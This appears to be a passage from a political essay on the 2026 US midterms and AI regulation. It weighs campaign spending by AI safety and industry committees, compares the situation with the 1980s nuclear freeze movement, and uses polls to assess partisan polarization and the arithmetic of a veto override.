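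Campaign spending also makes the result harder to interpret. Leading the Future, a campaign committee set up to discourage AI regulation, had started with more than $100 million. In mid-October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that it had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of election funding. Industry committees did badly in the election and safety committees did well, but in a Democratic landslide, a committee that had simply backed Democrats in close races would also have done well. Industry-backed groups had complained before the election that safety groups were trying to take credit for wins they wouldn't be responsible for, and they were probably right about this.

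A group that pays for a winning candidate's advertisements may get a meeting with her, but the spending doesn't entitle it to speak for the people who saw them, most of whom never learned who had paid. The group can fairly remind her of her promises, as anyone can, and tell her voters if she breaks them.

The election could still make campaigners more powerful as spokesmen. Just before the vote, Hashim and colleagues reported Greg Casar's promise that Democrats would haul the heads of AI companies before Congress if they won the House. Such hearings could also include witnesses from outside the industry. According to Salkin, a committee can make a witness the public's informal representative merely by treating him as one. A new chairman who believes his party won on AI and wants to hear from the voters who elected it may well call on a safety group. The group would do well to correct him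 before answering his questions.

### The nuclear freeze and the problem of party

Something similar happened in the early 1980s, when a citizens' movement proposed a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In May 1982 a poll by CBS News and the *New York Times* found that 72% of Americans favoured a freeze, but most opposed one that would leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger. That year voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding version. The Democrats took up the cause, and their candidate, Walter Mondale, ran on it in 1984. Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, carried 49 states while polls still showed large majorities for it.

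The freeze campaigners had better evidence of public support than AI safety activists have now, because millions of people had voted for their actual demand. That support didn't decide who became president, because voters who wanted a freeze could care more about electing Reagan. But it was of some use. Reagan softened his language about the Soviet Union in 1984, and three years later he signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles, though historians disagree about how much the movement contributed. The majority on AI looks sturdier in one respect. Most voters still preferred stricter regulation when Change Research asked them about falling behind China, whereas the freeze lost its majority when the pollster mentioned a Soviet advantage.

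In 1984 the majority held even after a party adopted its cause. It is uncertain whether the AI majority would do the same, partly because neither party was closely identified with the issue before the election. In July 51% of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Democrats will now control Congress, so any AI law will probably be seen as theirs, and some Republicans may turn against it for that reason alone.

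In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, forum contributor garrison (2026) thinks activists worry too much about this. He argues that when a politician adopts a popular policy, the politician looks better and the policy looks no worse. He points out that Trump retreated on tariffs under intense partisan attack, and that right-wing commenters praised Bernie Sanders, whom they otherwise despise, for opposing a brand of surveillance camera. These examples show that partisan criticism can work when a policy is already unpopular, but not what happens to opinion over several years, once voters learn which side their party is on. Climate change is a counterexample. In 1998 almost equal shares of Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun, and ten years later the parties were more than 30 points apart.

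The evidence from September of a partisan gap is mixed. YouGov found Republicans much less likely than Democrats to call the risks very serious. But in the Politico poll, 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. YouGov's poll began three days after Trump's attack, and without an earlier figure for Republicans it is impossible to tell whether he caused the gap or appealed to an existing one.

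In June, 82% of Democrats, 74% of independents and 77% of Republicans preferred safety standards to no regulation. By a rough calculation that treats the three groups as equal in size, overall support would fall from 78% to about 65% if half of the Republicans who preferred standards changed their minds. On the same assumptions, support for the Sanders and Casar proposal would fall from 68% to about 58%. Both would still be majorities, but campaigners could no longer say that the parties agreed.

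That would be a serious loss in Washington, because a president can veto a bill that most of the country wants. Hashim's early count gave the Democrats up to 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Overriding a veto with every member voting takes 67 and 290, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Those members will care more about what Republicans in their own states and districts think of AI than about what Americans overall think, and few pollsters have surveyed enough of those Republicans to measure their views.
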